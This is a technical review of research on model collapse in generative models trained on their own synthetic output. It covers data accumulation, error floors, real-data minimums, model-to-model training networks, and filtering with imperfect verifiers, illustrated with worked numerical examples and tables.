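Dey and Donoho's proof fixes the number of rounds and then lets the sample size grow without limit. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, object that the share of real data then stays constant, so the proof does not show what happens in long loops, where that share approaches zero. They filled this gap for maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the model that makes the training data most probable. If small changes in a model's settings cause only small changes in its output, accumulating data keeps the error close to that of the first fit even as the share of real data vanishes. The samples per round need to grow only about as fast as the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. Barzilai and Shamir think that neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately.

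Barzilai and Shamir also proved that accumulating data can fail when the smoothness condition does not hold. In their example, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the available models can also put a little probability between 2 and 3. The first model is nearly perfect but gives that second region a tiny probability. When it generates new data, there is a fixed chance, however large the sample, that at least one point lands there. The model family is designed so that putting an extremely narrow spike on this stray point raises the probability the model assigns to the whole dataset. The second model therefore includes the spike and ends up far from the true distribution, although all the real data are still in its training set. They call the construction artificial and doubt that it would work with smoother models, but it shows that keeping old data is not enough by itself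 to prevent collapse.

### Errors that repeat every round

The bound of 1.645 depends on errors that average to zero. Training can also introduce a bias that pushes every model in the same direction, and dilution works less well against it.

Suppose each model's output is shifted by a fixed amount b relative to the data it trained on. Under replace, the shift after 100 rounds is 100b. Under accumulate, each new batch moves the pool's average by b divided by the number of batches. These movements add up to b(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...), so the drift never stops, but it grows much more slowly. The hundredth model is off by 5.2b, including its own shift of b, and the ten-thousandth by 9.8b.

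Kernel density estimation has a bias of this kind. It places a small bump on every data point and adds up the bumps to get a smooth distribution. Samples from that distribution are slightly more spread out than the data, so the estimate spreads out a little more every round. Kazdan and colleagues found that with the most basic settings, the test loss may grow without limit, though very slowly, even under accumulate. A better choice of bump width prevents this. In some runs, synthetic data even lowered the test loss because the new points filled gaps between the real ones.

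Dey and Donoho also saw a slow rise when they trained logistic regressions to classify small photographs from features that neural networks had extracted. The test loss rose under accumulate, though more slowly than under replace. They had stopped each fit early to save computing time, which could bias every round in the same way. On four small tables of data, including medical records and the Titanic's passenger list, the loss barely rose in 50 rounds of accumulate. A repeated bias would also explain the autoencoders' slowly rising error, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave the cause open.

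Dilution also works only if each new batch is a smaller share of the pool than the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention an experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which image models deteriorated quickly despite accumulating data. The decline seems to have occurred only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as the whole pool held. Every new batch then makes up two-thirds of the pool, so a bias of b moves the average by two-thirds of b each round, almost as fast as under replace. Schaeffer and colleagues note that some guarantees for accumulate hold only if the amount of synthetic data grows no faster than linearly.

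### Keeping the data on a fixed training budget

Accumulating data takes more compute every round. The hundredth model trains on 100 times as much data as the first, and the first hundred models together train on 5,050 times as much. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested fixed-budget accumulation, which keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of constant size.

"Collapse or Thrive?" tests a middle case in which all data are kept but each new model trains on a fixed-size sample of them. It covers five settings: Gaussian fitting, kernel density estimation, linear regression, fine-tuned language models, and small language models trained from scratch on TinyStories. In all five, the test loss was higher than when models trained on all the accumulated data, but lower than when each generation's synthetic data replaced the old data. The loss rose slowly and usually levelled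 off, whereas with replacement it typically kept climbing.

A curve that looks level after 100 rounds could still be rising. Dey and Donoho simulated a million runs of a similar loop and could not tell whether the error was converging or growing very slowly. In the simplest case, estimating an average from large samples, it converges. Each model now has an extra error because it trains on only T of the pool's points. This adds almost c to the model's error in every round, but it affects the pool only through the next synthetic batch, so its lasting effect shrinks in the same way as the other noise. The total error approaches (π²/2 − 2) × c, or about 2.93c. With c = 0.1, that is 0.29, compared with 0.16 under accumulate. By the hundredth round, only about 1 percent of each training sample is real.

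Rare words are also less likely to disappear than when new data replace the old, because a word missing from one sample is still in the pool and may appear in the next.

Even when the loss stays bounded, adding synthetic data can raise it. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Gemma 2 model on different mixtures of real and synthetic examples. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones lowered the test loss. With more real examples, synthetic ones almost always raised it, and some purely real datasets beat mixtures that contained ten times as many real examples. *Model non-collapse* (2025) proves that, when estimating the frequencies of words or other categories, the loop does worse than a learner given only real data if the real share of new data falls to zero, however slowly. Some researchers, including Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues in *Strong Model Collapse*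 (2025), count any such shortfall as collapse.

### Restarting from a base model or carrying weights forward

Gerstgrasser and colleagues started every language model from random weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers often start instead from an existing model, whose weights store what it learned from real text. Restarting from that model each round also keeps old information, even if the developers delete the data.

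*SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, again with OPT-125M. The experiment ran for 50 generations on 1,000 short passages from software documentation. In each generation, the model wrote a continuation of every passage, and the next model trained only on those continuations. In one version, every generation started from the original OPT-125M weights, while in the other, each started from the previous generation's weights.

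The study measured how varied the models' answers were, not test loss. Every model answered the same set of prompts, and a separate program turned each answer into a list of 384 numbers, placing similar texts close together. The main score is the logarithm of a determinant, which reflects how much space the answers fill and falls as they become more alike.

| Generation | Change in score, restarting from the base model | Change in score, carrying weights forward |
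|---|---|---|
| 6 | −135 | −156 |
| 20 | −136 | −1,223 |
| 35 | −159 | −305 |
| 42 | −152 | −2,192 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

The versions with restarts and with weights carried forward looked similar for the first six generations, then diverged. Judging by the final scores, the squared spread of the answers, averaged over the 384 dimensions, fell by about a third with restarts and by about 98 percent without them. The text became more repetitive in both versions. The chance that two randomly chosen short phrases were identical was about 1 in 10,000 in the original model's answers. By generation 50, it had risen to 1 in 75 with restarts and 1 in 10 with weights carried forward.

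Gu and colleagues describe the version with restarts as contracting gradually. Their figures look more like a quick drop followed by a plateau, since the score was already down 139 in generation 5 and then fluctuated between −108 and −181. The base model seems to have limited the damage, because on TinyStories, where models restarted from random weights, the loss was still rising between the fourth and tenth generations when new data replaced the old.

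However, the comparison does not control for training length. Each generation trained for five passes over its data, so the model that carried its weights forward had trained for 250 passes by the end, while each restarted model had trained for five. Training a small model for that long on 1,000 short passages could make its output less varied even if people had written all of them. The experiment has no run that trains equally long on human-written text, so it cannot show how much of the extra loss of variety came from the model training on its own output.

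## How much real data does a loop need, and does it keep improving?

An accumulate loop keeps the model's error within a fixed bound, but that doesn't ensure self-improvement, which requires further rounds to make the model better. In the regression example, the error rose from 0.10 to 0.16 and stayed there, however much synthetic data later rounds added.

Developers normally rely on accuracy improving steadily as they add training data. Test error falls roughly as a power of the amount of data, a pattern called a scaling law. For instance, if error falls as one over the cube root of the number of examples, eight times as much data halves it. Adding synthetic data may or may not keep reducing error in this way, depending on what is wrong with the data.

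### Synthetic data with the tail cut off

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) works out how the scaling law changes when the training data come from a model that has lost its rare cases. The simplest learner in the paper only memorises. Its data consist of numbered facts, each with one right answer, and fact number i comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/i^β, a pattern similar to that of word frequencies. The learner answers a question correctly if the fact appeared in its training data and fails otherwise, so its error is the share of questions about facts missing from that data.

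With T real examples, the error falls in proportion to T^−(1−1/β). For β = 1.5, that is one over the cube root of T. If a model generates the examples and never mentions any fact beyond the k-th, the error becomes, up to constant factors,

T^−(1−1/β) + k^−(β−1).

More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. With β = 1.5 and a cut-off at fact 10,000, about 0.8 percent of real questions concern facts beyond the cut-off, which a model cannot learn from any amount of synthetic data. The 10,000th fact comes up about once in 2.6 million real examples, so after several million synthetic examples, adding more has almost no effect.

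Developers cause such a cut when they restrict a model to the more likely words. It also happens without this restriction, because a generator trained on T₀ real examples has missed most facts rarer than one in T₀. The plateau is then about as high as the generator's own error, and training a new model on more of the generator's output does not lower it. In a replace loop, each generation raises the plateau by roughly the same amount.

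Dohmatob and colleagues tested this by training a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. With real examples, the network learned new divisors in bursts as the training set grew. With examples generated by an earlier model, progress tapered off and some of those bursts never happened. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Wikipedia text and on versions the model had generated, and report that the results agreed with the theory.

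Any share of real data, however small, eventually ends the plateau. If a share π of the examples is real, the plateau lasts until the total number of examples T reaches about k^β/π, and then the error falls again as (πT)^−(1−1/β). Since πT is the number of real examples, the learner eventually does about as well as it would have on those alone. With 1 percent real data, it therefore needs about a hundred times as many examples to reach the same error as it would with only real data. The recovery is clearest when every question has a single right answer, as in arithmetic, and weaker when several answers are possible with different probabilities.

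### Synthetic data with wrong answers

The generator in *A Tale of Tails* leaves out rare facts but never gets a fact wrong, so its output doesn't contradict the real data. *Strong Model Collapse* deals with a source whose answers are wrong. Dohmatob and colleagues fit a linear regression to a pool in which a share p of the examples is synthetic. The synthetic answers come from weights that differ from the true weights w\* by a fixed amount δ. Given plenty of data, the best fit to the pool is the weighted average of the two sources:

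(1 − p) × w\* + p × (w\* + δ) = w\* + pδ.

If D is the synthetic source's squared error on new questions, the pooled model's error cannot fall below p²D. Adding more data at the same p reduces the effect of noise but does not lower this limit.

According to the paper's abstract, synthetic data making up as little as 1 percent of the total can stop larger training sets from improving performance. The formula also gives the height of the floor. In the earlier regression with ten inputs, we can set D to 0.1, the error of the first model. The ordinary error from noise is about 10/n for a pool of n examples.

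| Synthetic share | Error floor | Pool size at which the ordinary error equals the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.025 | 400 |
| 10% | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.00001 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 0.0000001 | 100 million |

Even a 0.1 percent share of synthetic data eventually halts improvement, but only once the error is a million times smaller than the synthetic source's own. "Collapse" here means that improvement stops, though the model may be excellent by then. On smaller datasets, synthetic examples can help by averaging out noise. In this example, a 10 percent share lowers the error until the pool reaches about 1,100 examples and raises it after that. Developers of large language models have enormous datasets, so they can't assume that a small error floor will never matter.

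The result depends on the synthetic source's quality staying constant as the dataset grows. If developers regenerate the synthetic data with better models, D falls and so does the floor. The synthetic answers are also unfiltered, and they all come from the same wrong model weights, so their errors point the same way and don't cancel. Giving the synthetic examples less weight lowers the floor, but developers can remove it only by reducing that weight towards zero as the dataset grows.

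Dohmatob and colleagues also define synthetic data unusually broadly, as any training data whose distribution differs from that of the real data. Human writing on the wrong subject could therefore count as synthetic, while machine-written answers that match the real distribution would not. For those answers, δ is zero and the floor disappears. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse, which is too broad a claim without the conditions on the source.

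Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem. In a simplified neural network, poor synthetic data harmed larger models more, up to the point where the model had as many parameters as training examples. Beyond that point, the theory predicts that extra size may reduce the damage but not eliminate it. Experiments with GPT-2 models on children's stories and with small image networks supported these predictions.

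### How little real data prevents runaway error

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues gave an early answer in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on Their Own Data* (2024). They treated a round of training as a function that turns one model into the next, and asked when repeated rounds would stay near a good model. According to the summary in *A Tale of Tails*, a loop is likely to degenerate on synthetic data alone, but can still learn if a high enough proportion of its data is real and certain technical conditions hold.

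A high proportion is sufficient for stability but not necessary, as the simplest possible loop shows. Suppose each round estimates an average from 10,000 numbers, a share π of them fresh real data and the rest drawn from the previous model. Leaving sampling noise aside, the new estimate is

π × true average + (1 − π) × old estimate,

so the old error shrinks by a factor of 1 − π. With half the data real, it halves every round. With 1 percent real data, it shrinks by only 1 percent, but it still shrinks, and the same holds for any share above zero. A general theorem has to cover less convenient models, in which training on synthetic data might amplify an error. Enough real data will outweigh that amplification, but where there is none, less will do. The accumulate loop is another counterexample, since Barzilai and Shamir proved that its error can stay bounded while the real share goes to zero.

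Sampling noise adds new error every round, so the total error levels off when each round adds as much as the shrinkage removes. The limit is 1/(π(2 − π)) times the expected squared error of a model trained once on 10,000 real numbers.

| Real numbers in each batch of 10,000 | Error limit, relative to one fit on 10,000 real numbers | Rounds to get halfway to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.3 | Fewer than 1 |
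| 1,000 | 5.3 | 3 |
| 100 | 50 | 34 |
| 10 | 500 | 350 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 3,500 |

The bottom row helps in judging a result reported in the press in June 2026. In *The internet is full of AI slop*, Caswell (2026) wrote on the technology site Tom's Guide that even tiny amounts of real human data may prevent AI from degrading itself. *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?* (2026), on the French site Techno-Science.net, named the journal *Physical Review Letters* as its source. The research they describe appears to be *Lost in Retraining*, a preprint by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025).

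Jangjoo and colleagues studied exponential families, which include the bell curve and tables of word frequencies. They found that adding one real data point each round can keep such models from losing variety, even as the number of synthetic points per round goes to infinity.

One real point among a million synthetic ones has almost no effect on a single fit, but in a loop the real points move the model towards the truth every round, while the sampling errors move it in random directions and partly cancel. A larger synthetic batch weakens the effect of the real points but also reduces the sampling errors, and over many rounds these two changes balance.

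After enough rounds, the probability of finding the loop at a model with settings θ is proportional to

exp(−2m × D_KL(q, θ)),

where m is the number of real points per round. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra test loss from using the model θ in place of the true distribution q. The size of the synthetic batch does not appear in the formula.

For the average, this means that a loop with m fresh real points per round ends up about as accurate as a model trained once on 2m real points. With one real point per round, the loop ends up about as accurate as a model trained on two, even if the first model learned from 10,000. A tiny amount of real data does prevent collapse in these models, if collapse means unlimited error or a total loss of variety, but it doesn't ensure that the models stay accurate. Training only on the real points saved from three rounds should produce a more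 accurate model than the loop eventually does.

Rare cases need more real data. In the four-word language, "axolotl" has a probability of 1 percent. With one real word per round and large synthetic batches, the formula implies that after many rounds the model gives "axolotl" a probability below 1 in 10,000 about 85 percent of the time. With 100 real words per round, this happens only about 0.02 percent of the time. A loop needs enough real data for rare cases to keep appearing in it, so no single minimum works for a whole language.

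Jangjoo and colleagues checked their formula on a model of ten magnets that can each point up or down. One real data point alongside 50 synthetic ones kept the model from collapsing over ten million rounds. They also tried regularisation, which nudges a model towards assumptions its developers chose in advance. This prevented collapse in the magnet model without any real data, but failed in a Poisson model, whose average count still fell to zero. Even where regularisation works, it can only keep the model near those assumptions, which may be wrong. They acknowledge that large neural networks operate in a very different regime from the models they analysed.

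The amount of synthetic data a loop can tolerate also depends on the training method. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that gave less weight to words the model already predicted with very high confidence, so that training wouldn't keep reinforcing the most common patterns. This delayed collapse but didn't prevent it. Models tolerated a proportion of synthetic data more than 2.3 times as high before showing signs of collapse.

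### Loops that receive no new real data

In the regression, a replace loop could keep its error bounded without more real data if its synthetic batches grew slightly faster than the round number. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* shows that bias can raise the required growth. If every fit is off in the same direction, by an amount that shrinks as one over the square root of the batch size, the batches must grow faster than the square of the round number, so the hundredth would need to be more than 10,000 times as large as the first. If the bias doesn't shrink as the batches grow, which can happen with beam search, no growth rate keeps the error bounded.

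Even a loop with a bounded error is unlikely to improve on its first model. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* includes a formula for the chance that a later model is closer to the truth than the first one, which learned from real data. If the estimates are unbiased, this chance is at most one half however fast the batches grow, and it doesn't depend on how much real data the loop started with. When each model estimates a single average from batches of constant size, the chance is 35 percent for the second model, 19 percent for the tenth and 6 percent for the hundredth. If the batch size grows as the round number to the power of 1.5, the chance levels off at about 28 percent.

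When a later model does better, it is because a random error happened to cancel part of an earlier one. Nothing inside the loop can identify these models. Someone could find them by testing against real data, but that would give the loop an outside signal.

### Models that train on one another

In practice, several companies release models whose output ends up on the web, and small models often learn from larger ones. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network with an arrow from each data source to every model that trains on it. They count a model as collapsed if its error grows without limit relative to the error of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

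Whether a model collapses in this sense depends on where its data originate. Some sources, such as real data and frozen models, are stable because they never retrain. A group of models is unstable if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source. Wu and colleagues proved, for linear regression and a wide class of other estimators, that the models in an unstable group collapse, as does every model that learns from them directly or indirectly. All other models avoid collapse. The proof assumes that every source supplies at least a fixed share of the data for each model that learns from it, and that batches don't grow too fast.

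A model can therefore collapse even if most of its training data are real. Suppose model A trains on 90 percent real data and 10 percent output from model B, which belongs to a group of models that train only on one another's output. B's errors drift without limit. A inherits a tenth of that drift, or a hundredth of B's squared error, so A's error also grows without limit. The real data slow this growth considerably but don't stop it.

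A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing, as long as all of the data trace back to stable sources. For example, when a student model learns from a frozen teacher, the student's error stays bounded because the teacher doesn't change. But the teacher's mistakes and gaps limit what the student can learn by imitation.

Small changes to the network can have large effects. In one of the paper's examples, a frozen model teaches four others directly, some of which also teach one another, and none of them collapses. If the frozen model starts retraining on the output of one of its students, all five collapse, including one that also learns from real data. Keeping an old model unchanged therefore protects a network in much the same way as keeping old data.

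The theorem covers an unlimited number of rounds and assumes that the pattern of arrows stays fixed. Real developers change their data sources and may drop a supplier whose output gets worse. The result is still a warning that a developer can't judge the risk only from the share of real data in its own training set. It also has to know where its suppliers get their data.

### Synthetic text in the training of large models

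Developers already use synthetic text on a large scale in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Typically, a model rephrases a web page, for example as a clearer explanation or a set of questions and answers. In *NeMo Data Designer*, a report on NVIDIA software for generating synthetic data, Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) say that rewritten and augmented web text usually contributes between tens of billions and trillions of tokens.

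In a large-scale study, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that rephrased text reduces the number of training tokens a model needs to reach a given loss, but only when developers mix it with natural text. One possible explanation, based on the theory of lost tails, is that rephrasing makes common material easier to learn while the natural text continues to supply the rare material. In research published in 2026, Hugging Face found that the wording and variety of the rephrasing instructions also strongly affect how well the resulting models perform.

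The gain from mixing is consistent with *Strong Model Collapse*, because a fixed share of flawed data can speed up learning at first and still impose a floor on the error later, as in the regression with 1,100 examples. A saving in training tokens also doesn't show that a loop would keep improving. For that, the model trained on the mixture would have to produce better training text than its predecessor did, and its successors would have to do the same.

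Rephrased text gets most of its information from the original human-written pages. A model that rewrites a page about volcanoes, for example, can clarify the explanation or add facts it learned elsewhere, but the topic and most of the content come from the page. This is still true if the human page is discarded after the rewrite.

In other cases, the information comes from a stronger model. Much smaller models learned to write simple stories by training on TinyStories, a collection generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The GPT-2 experiments in *Strong Model Collapse* used a reproduction of that collection written by Mixtral-8x7B, a much larger open model. A small model can improve a great deal by learning from a large one, but this transfer of ability gives no reason to expect that the large model would improve by training on its own stories.

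NVIDIA's software also shows how developers protect the tail. Its users can specify how often each topic, style or kind of person should appear, instead of asking a model for random examples. The program draws these attributes at random in the chosen proportions and adds them to the model's instructions. In the four-word language, a developer could require "axolotl" in 1 percent of the requests, and the word would keep appearing even if the model would almost never choose it on its own. The variety then comes from the developer's specification, so it is limited by what the developer knows to be rare. Greco and colleagues combine this control with real source documents and automatic checks that reject faulty examples, so their pipeline differs in several ways from a loop that imitates its own unfiltered output.

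## Can filtering turn decay into improvement?

Unfiltered synthetic data can at best keep a loop near its first model, because nothing in the data separates that model's good outputs from its bad ones. If a verifier accepts or rejects each output and the next model trains only on the accepted ones, the target of the training moves. An output's share of the new data is

new share = old share × its acceptance rate / the average acceptance rate.

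Plain imitation is the special case in which the verifier accepts every output. Suppose instead that, in the four-word language, the verifier always accepts "axolotl" and accepts the other words half the time. "Axolotl" then rises from 1 percent of the old model's output to 2 percent of the new training data, so even a new model that copies its data perfectly will differ from the old one.

The information behind this shift comes from the verifier. An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit, so a million verdicts add at most 125 kilobytes. They add less if one outcome is more common. When a verifier accepts 20 percent of outputs, for example, each verdict carries 0.72 bits on average. The total is tiny beside a text collection, but the verdicts show where the model goes wrong. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) groups past results with synthetic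 data in much the same way, with closed-loop self-training as the failure and generation plus an external check as a success.

### Good answers the model cannot pick out

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues tested filtering in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) on a task where a computer can check every answer. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, which here are five numbers that characterise a five-by-five table, or matrix. They counted an answer as right if its total error was below 1 percent of the eigenvalues' total size.

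The model's greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at each step, was right 20.2 percent of the time. A beam search that produced 50 candidates per matrix found at least one right answer 60.4 percent of the time. But the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability was right only 19.2 percent of the time, so the model often produced a right answer without ranking it first.

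Feng and colleagues then trained new models from scratch on the first model's greedy answers to new matrices. Without a filter, 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the first model had learned from, gave a model worse than the first. With a perfect verifier that removed the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled. (A program that can check eigenvalues perfectly can also calculate them, so nobody needs this particular loop. Filtering is useful in practice where checking is easier than solving.)

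Another experiment used a million examples and a looser tolerance of 2 percent. It compared new models with existing models trained further on the same data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training.

| Training data | New model | First model, trained further (66% before) | Better model, trained further (93% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answers, unfiltered | 60.5 | 61.6 | 75.6 |
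| Greedy answers, wrong ones removed | 72.1 | 61.8 | 82.1 |
| Best of 50 candidates | 84.0 | 74.1 | 87.3 |

Removing wrong answers helped a new model but did almost nothing for the first model, presumably because it already got the remaining examples right. The first model improved only when the data included good answers other than its first choice. The better model got worse on all three datasets, so even well-filtered data can harm a model that is better than the one that generated the data.

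Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, derived a similar effect for linear regression. If a model's answers vary little, an exact verifier mostly accepts the ones the model already fits well, so training on them changes little. Adding some randomness helps because it gives the verifier more varied answers to choose from. They also found that when only part of the model is retrained, tightening the filter first lowers the error and then raises it, as fewer examples survive.

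### How good the verifier has to be

Real verifiers make mistakes in both directions. Suppose a verifier keeps a fraction f of the right answers and a fraction g of the wrong ones, and the generating model has an error rate of p. Of N answers, it keeps (1 − p) × f × N right ones and p × g × N wrong ones. The right ones are in the majority if

(1 − p) × f > p × g,

which rearranges to

p < 1/(1 + g/f).

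With f = 0.9 and g = 0.3, the threshold is 0.75. For 1,000 answers, the filter gives:

| Error rate before filtering | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share right after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 360 | 180 | 67% |
| 75% | 225 | 225 | 50% |
| 80% | 180 | 240 | 43% |

Feng and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, a new simple classifier choosing between two labels matches the best possible one if the error rate is below this threshold and gets every case wrong if it is above. With only two labels, each wrong label pushes the classifier in exactly the opposite direction to a right one, so with enough data only the majority matters. The threshold is 0.5 without a filter, where f equals g, and 1 with a perfect filter, where g is zero.

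The theorem is more optimistic than it looks, because it implies that even unfiltered data with 40 percent wrong labels produce a perfect classifier. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, object that the theorem treats the generating model's mistakes as random label noise. A real model's mistakes follow a pattern, like those behind the error floor in *Strong Model Collapse*. Feng and colleagues' simulations hint at such a floor. With a verifier that was wrong in about 8 percent of cases, training on around 10,000 examples worked better than training on more.

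In other respects the theorem is too pessimistic. The eigenvalue model had an error rate of about 80 percent, so the two-label theory predicts that a model trained on its unfiltered answers would fail completely. The new model was only somewhat worse than the first. With two labels, every wrong answer is the same opposite label, but an eigenvalue can be wrong in many ways. Many of the wrong answers were also close, since two-thirds of the greedy answers were within 2 percent of the correct value. Feng and colleagues also tried verifiers that kept every right answer and some of the wrong ones. The new model became more accurate than the first when the formula's threshold was about 0.65, which corresponds to keeping about 54 percent of the wrong answers. They describe 0.65 as close to the first model's error rate, but their reported accuracy of 20.2 percent implies an error rate of 0.80. By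 that figure, the new model surpassed the first while two-thirds of its training answers were still wrong.

### Filters that let mistakes through

Later experiments with computer code also found a gradual decline rather than a sudden failure. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 1,300 of its own solutions to programming problems, plus a fixed set of reference solutions, and varied how many of the 1,300 were correct. The model's success rate on new problems rose by 7.4 percentage points when all were correct, 3.6 points when half were, and 1.9 points when a quarter were. The gain was proportional to the share of correct solutions, even below one half. A likely reason is that wrong programs fail in many different ways and so don't reinforce one another.

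Accepting wrong solutions did much more harm than rejecting right ones. Throwing away three-quarters of the right solutions made no measurable difference, as long as enough were left to fill the training set. Letting in wrong solutions until they made up a quarter of the data lowered the score by 1.6 points. The threshold formula has the same asymmetry. If g is zero, f drops out, so a verifier that rejects most good work still gives clean data.

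In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues had a larger model write complete video games and kept only the projects that launched without errors. After three rounds, the share of clean launches rose from 8.8 to 42.2 percent on kinds of game absent from the training data. To isolate the effect of the filter, they repeated the first round with a lenient check that accepted 887 of 888 projects, of which only 73 launched cleanly. The success rate was 8.6 percent, compared with 13.6 percent under the strict check. A game that launches may still be bad. However, a judge that played no part in the training found that the share of projects that both launched and followed their instructions rose from 5 to 14 percent.

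Several rounds of filtering can also succeed when a model starts above the one-round threshold. If each new model reproduces the proportions in its training data, every round multiplies the odds of a right answer by f/g. With f = 0.9 and g = 0.3, the odds triple. A model that starts with 80 percent wrong answers gives 57 percent wrong answers after one round, 31 percent after two and 5 percent after four. Long-run success then requires only that f exceed g. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues derived the same condition for reinforcement learning with an unreliable test.

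But f and g are averages, so they can hide a particular mistake that the verifier always accepts. Suppose 1 percent of the first model's answers contain such a mistake, while 20 percent are right and the verifier accepts 90 percent of those. The ratio of these mistaken answers to right answers grows by about 11 percent each round, so they outnumber the right answers after 29 rounds, even though the verifier rejects most other mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate: random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to exploit may cause it to stall or collapse.

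A simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) had a teacher correct the answers that a verifier rejected, then retrained the model on the corrections. Wrong answers in the verifier's blind spot were accepted, so the teacher never corrected them. Over eight rounds, the share of answers that were wrong but accepted fell from 33 to 25 percent and then levelled off. The model's overall error ended at 30 percent, compared with 28 percent under a perfect verifier and the same retraining rule, so the blind spot added little to the overall error. However, most of the remaining mistakes were ones the verifier couldn't detect.

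### A stronger model that selected poorly

A news article has no single right summary, so a verifier has to rank the candidates. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professionally written summaries. They then had the fine-tuned model summarise all the articles, and trained new copies of Llama-2 on selections from its output. They scored the new models by how many words their summaries shared with the professional ones.

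They compared four ways of selecting summaries:

- **By overlap with the professional summary.** This worked best. Training on the top eighth of the synthetic summaries even beat training on all the professional ones. The selection used the same score as the final test, though, and it drew on a professional summary for every article.
- **By Llama-3.** This newer model, fine-tuned on the whole collection, wrote better summaries than the generator. The researchers kept the summaries to which it gave the highest probability, but the results were about as good as random selection.
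- **By the generator itself.** Keeping the summaries that it found most probable produced a model better than the generator.
- **At random.** With as many examples as the generator had trained on, the new model was worse than the generator. With more data it nearly caught up.

Llama-3's failure shows that being good at a task doesn't guarantee being good at judging another model's attempts. A high probability under Llama-3 may mainly mean that a summary resembles Llama-3's own style. Feng and colleagues point out that Llama-3's judgements were less closely related to Llama-2's output than Llama-2's own judgements were. They generalised f and g to graded scores, and the resulting threshold predicted the ranking of the selectors before any training. Calculating the threshold requires far fewer reference summaries than a training set would.

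Self-selection is more puzzling, because it did nothing for the eigenvalue model. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model chose among. The eigenvalue model chose among answers to the same question, whereas Llama-2 chose among article-summary pairs, most of them based on articles absent from its original training data, which brought in information from outside the model. That can't be the whole explanation, since random selection used the same pool of articles and produced no gain. Self-selection also favoured easy examples, and the combination of new articles and easy examples may explain the gain. This was a single round, so it doesn't show that a model can keep improving by judging itself.

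### Where repeated filtering leads

If a verifier is slightly biased, repeated filtering and retraining transfers the bias to the model. Suppose a model has to estimate a quantity whose true value is 10, but the verifier gives the highest scores to answers near 10.5. Each round moves the model's estimate closer to 10.5, say by half the remaining distance. The table shows how far the estimate is from the true value.

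| Round | First model at 12 | First model at 9 | First model at 10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first loop improves and levels off, the second improves and then gets worse, and the third gets worse from the start. All three end up with the verifier's error. In the second loop, the verifier would accept more answers each round even as the estimate moved away from the truth, so detecting the reversal requires another outside signal.

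Yi and colleagues proved a result of this kind for linear regression. Their verifier accepts data consistent with a range of plausible values that includes the true one. If the number of accepted examples grows from round to round, the model converges to the centre of that range, which they call the verifier's "knowledge center". A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same point. Without a verifier, the model has no systematic tendency to move in any direction.

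They also trained an image model on 500 real handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. In each round, a second network (the verifier), trained to recognise real digits, selected the most realistic tenth of that output. On a standard measure of distance from real images, the model reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on 60,000 real digits. But the best verifier was also trained on 60,000 real digits, so the loop was passing on knowledge the verifier already had. With weaker verifiers, the model stopped improving early or began to get worse.

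In a third test, a small language model summarised news for 15 rounds, each time retraining on the one-eighth of its summaries that best matched human ones. It improved at first and then levelled off, while an unfiltered loop stayed near its starting score. The verifier was accurate by the measure used in the test, so verifier bias probably doesn't explain the plateau. Model size and the supply of articles also limit how much a loop can improve.

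Other theorems give more favorable results for accurate verifiers. Sheen and Zhou show that with a strict enough exact verifier, the first model's error shrinks by a constant factor each round. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) prove that a loop can converge to an optimal language model even if almost all its non-synthetic data are poor. Their method focuses on the examples that are hardest for the current model. According to Yi and colleagues, the proof assumes a reliable measure of quality, so it doesn't contradict the result for biased verifiers.

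### What curated loops lose

People also act as verifiers when they choose which synthetic images or texts to share. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. One public dataset consists of these enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from the users' choices.

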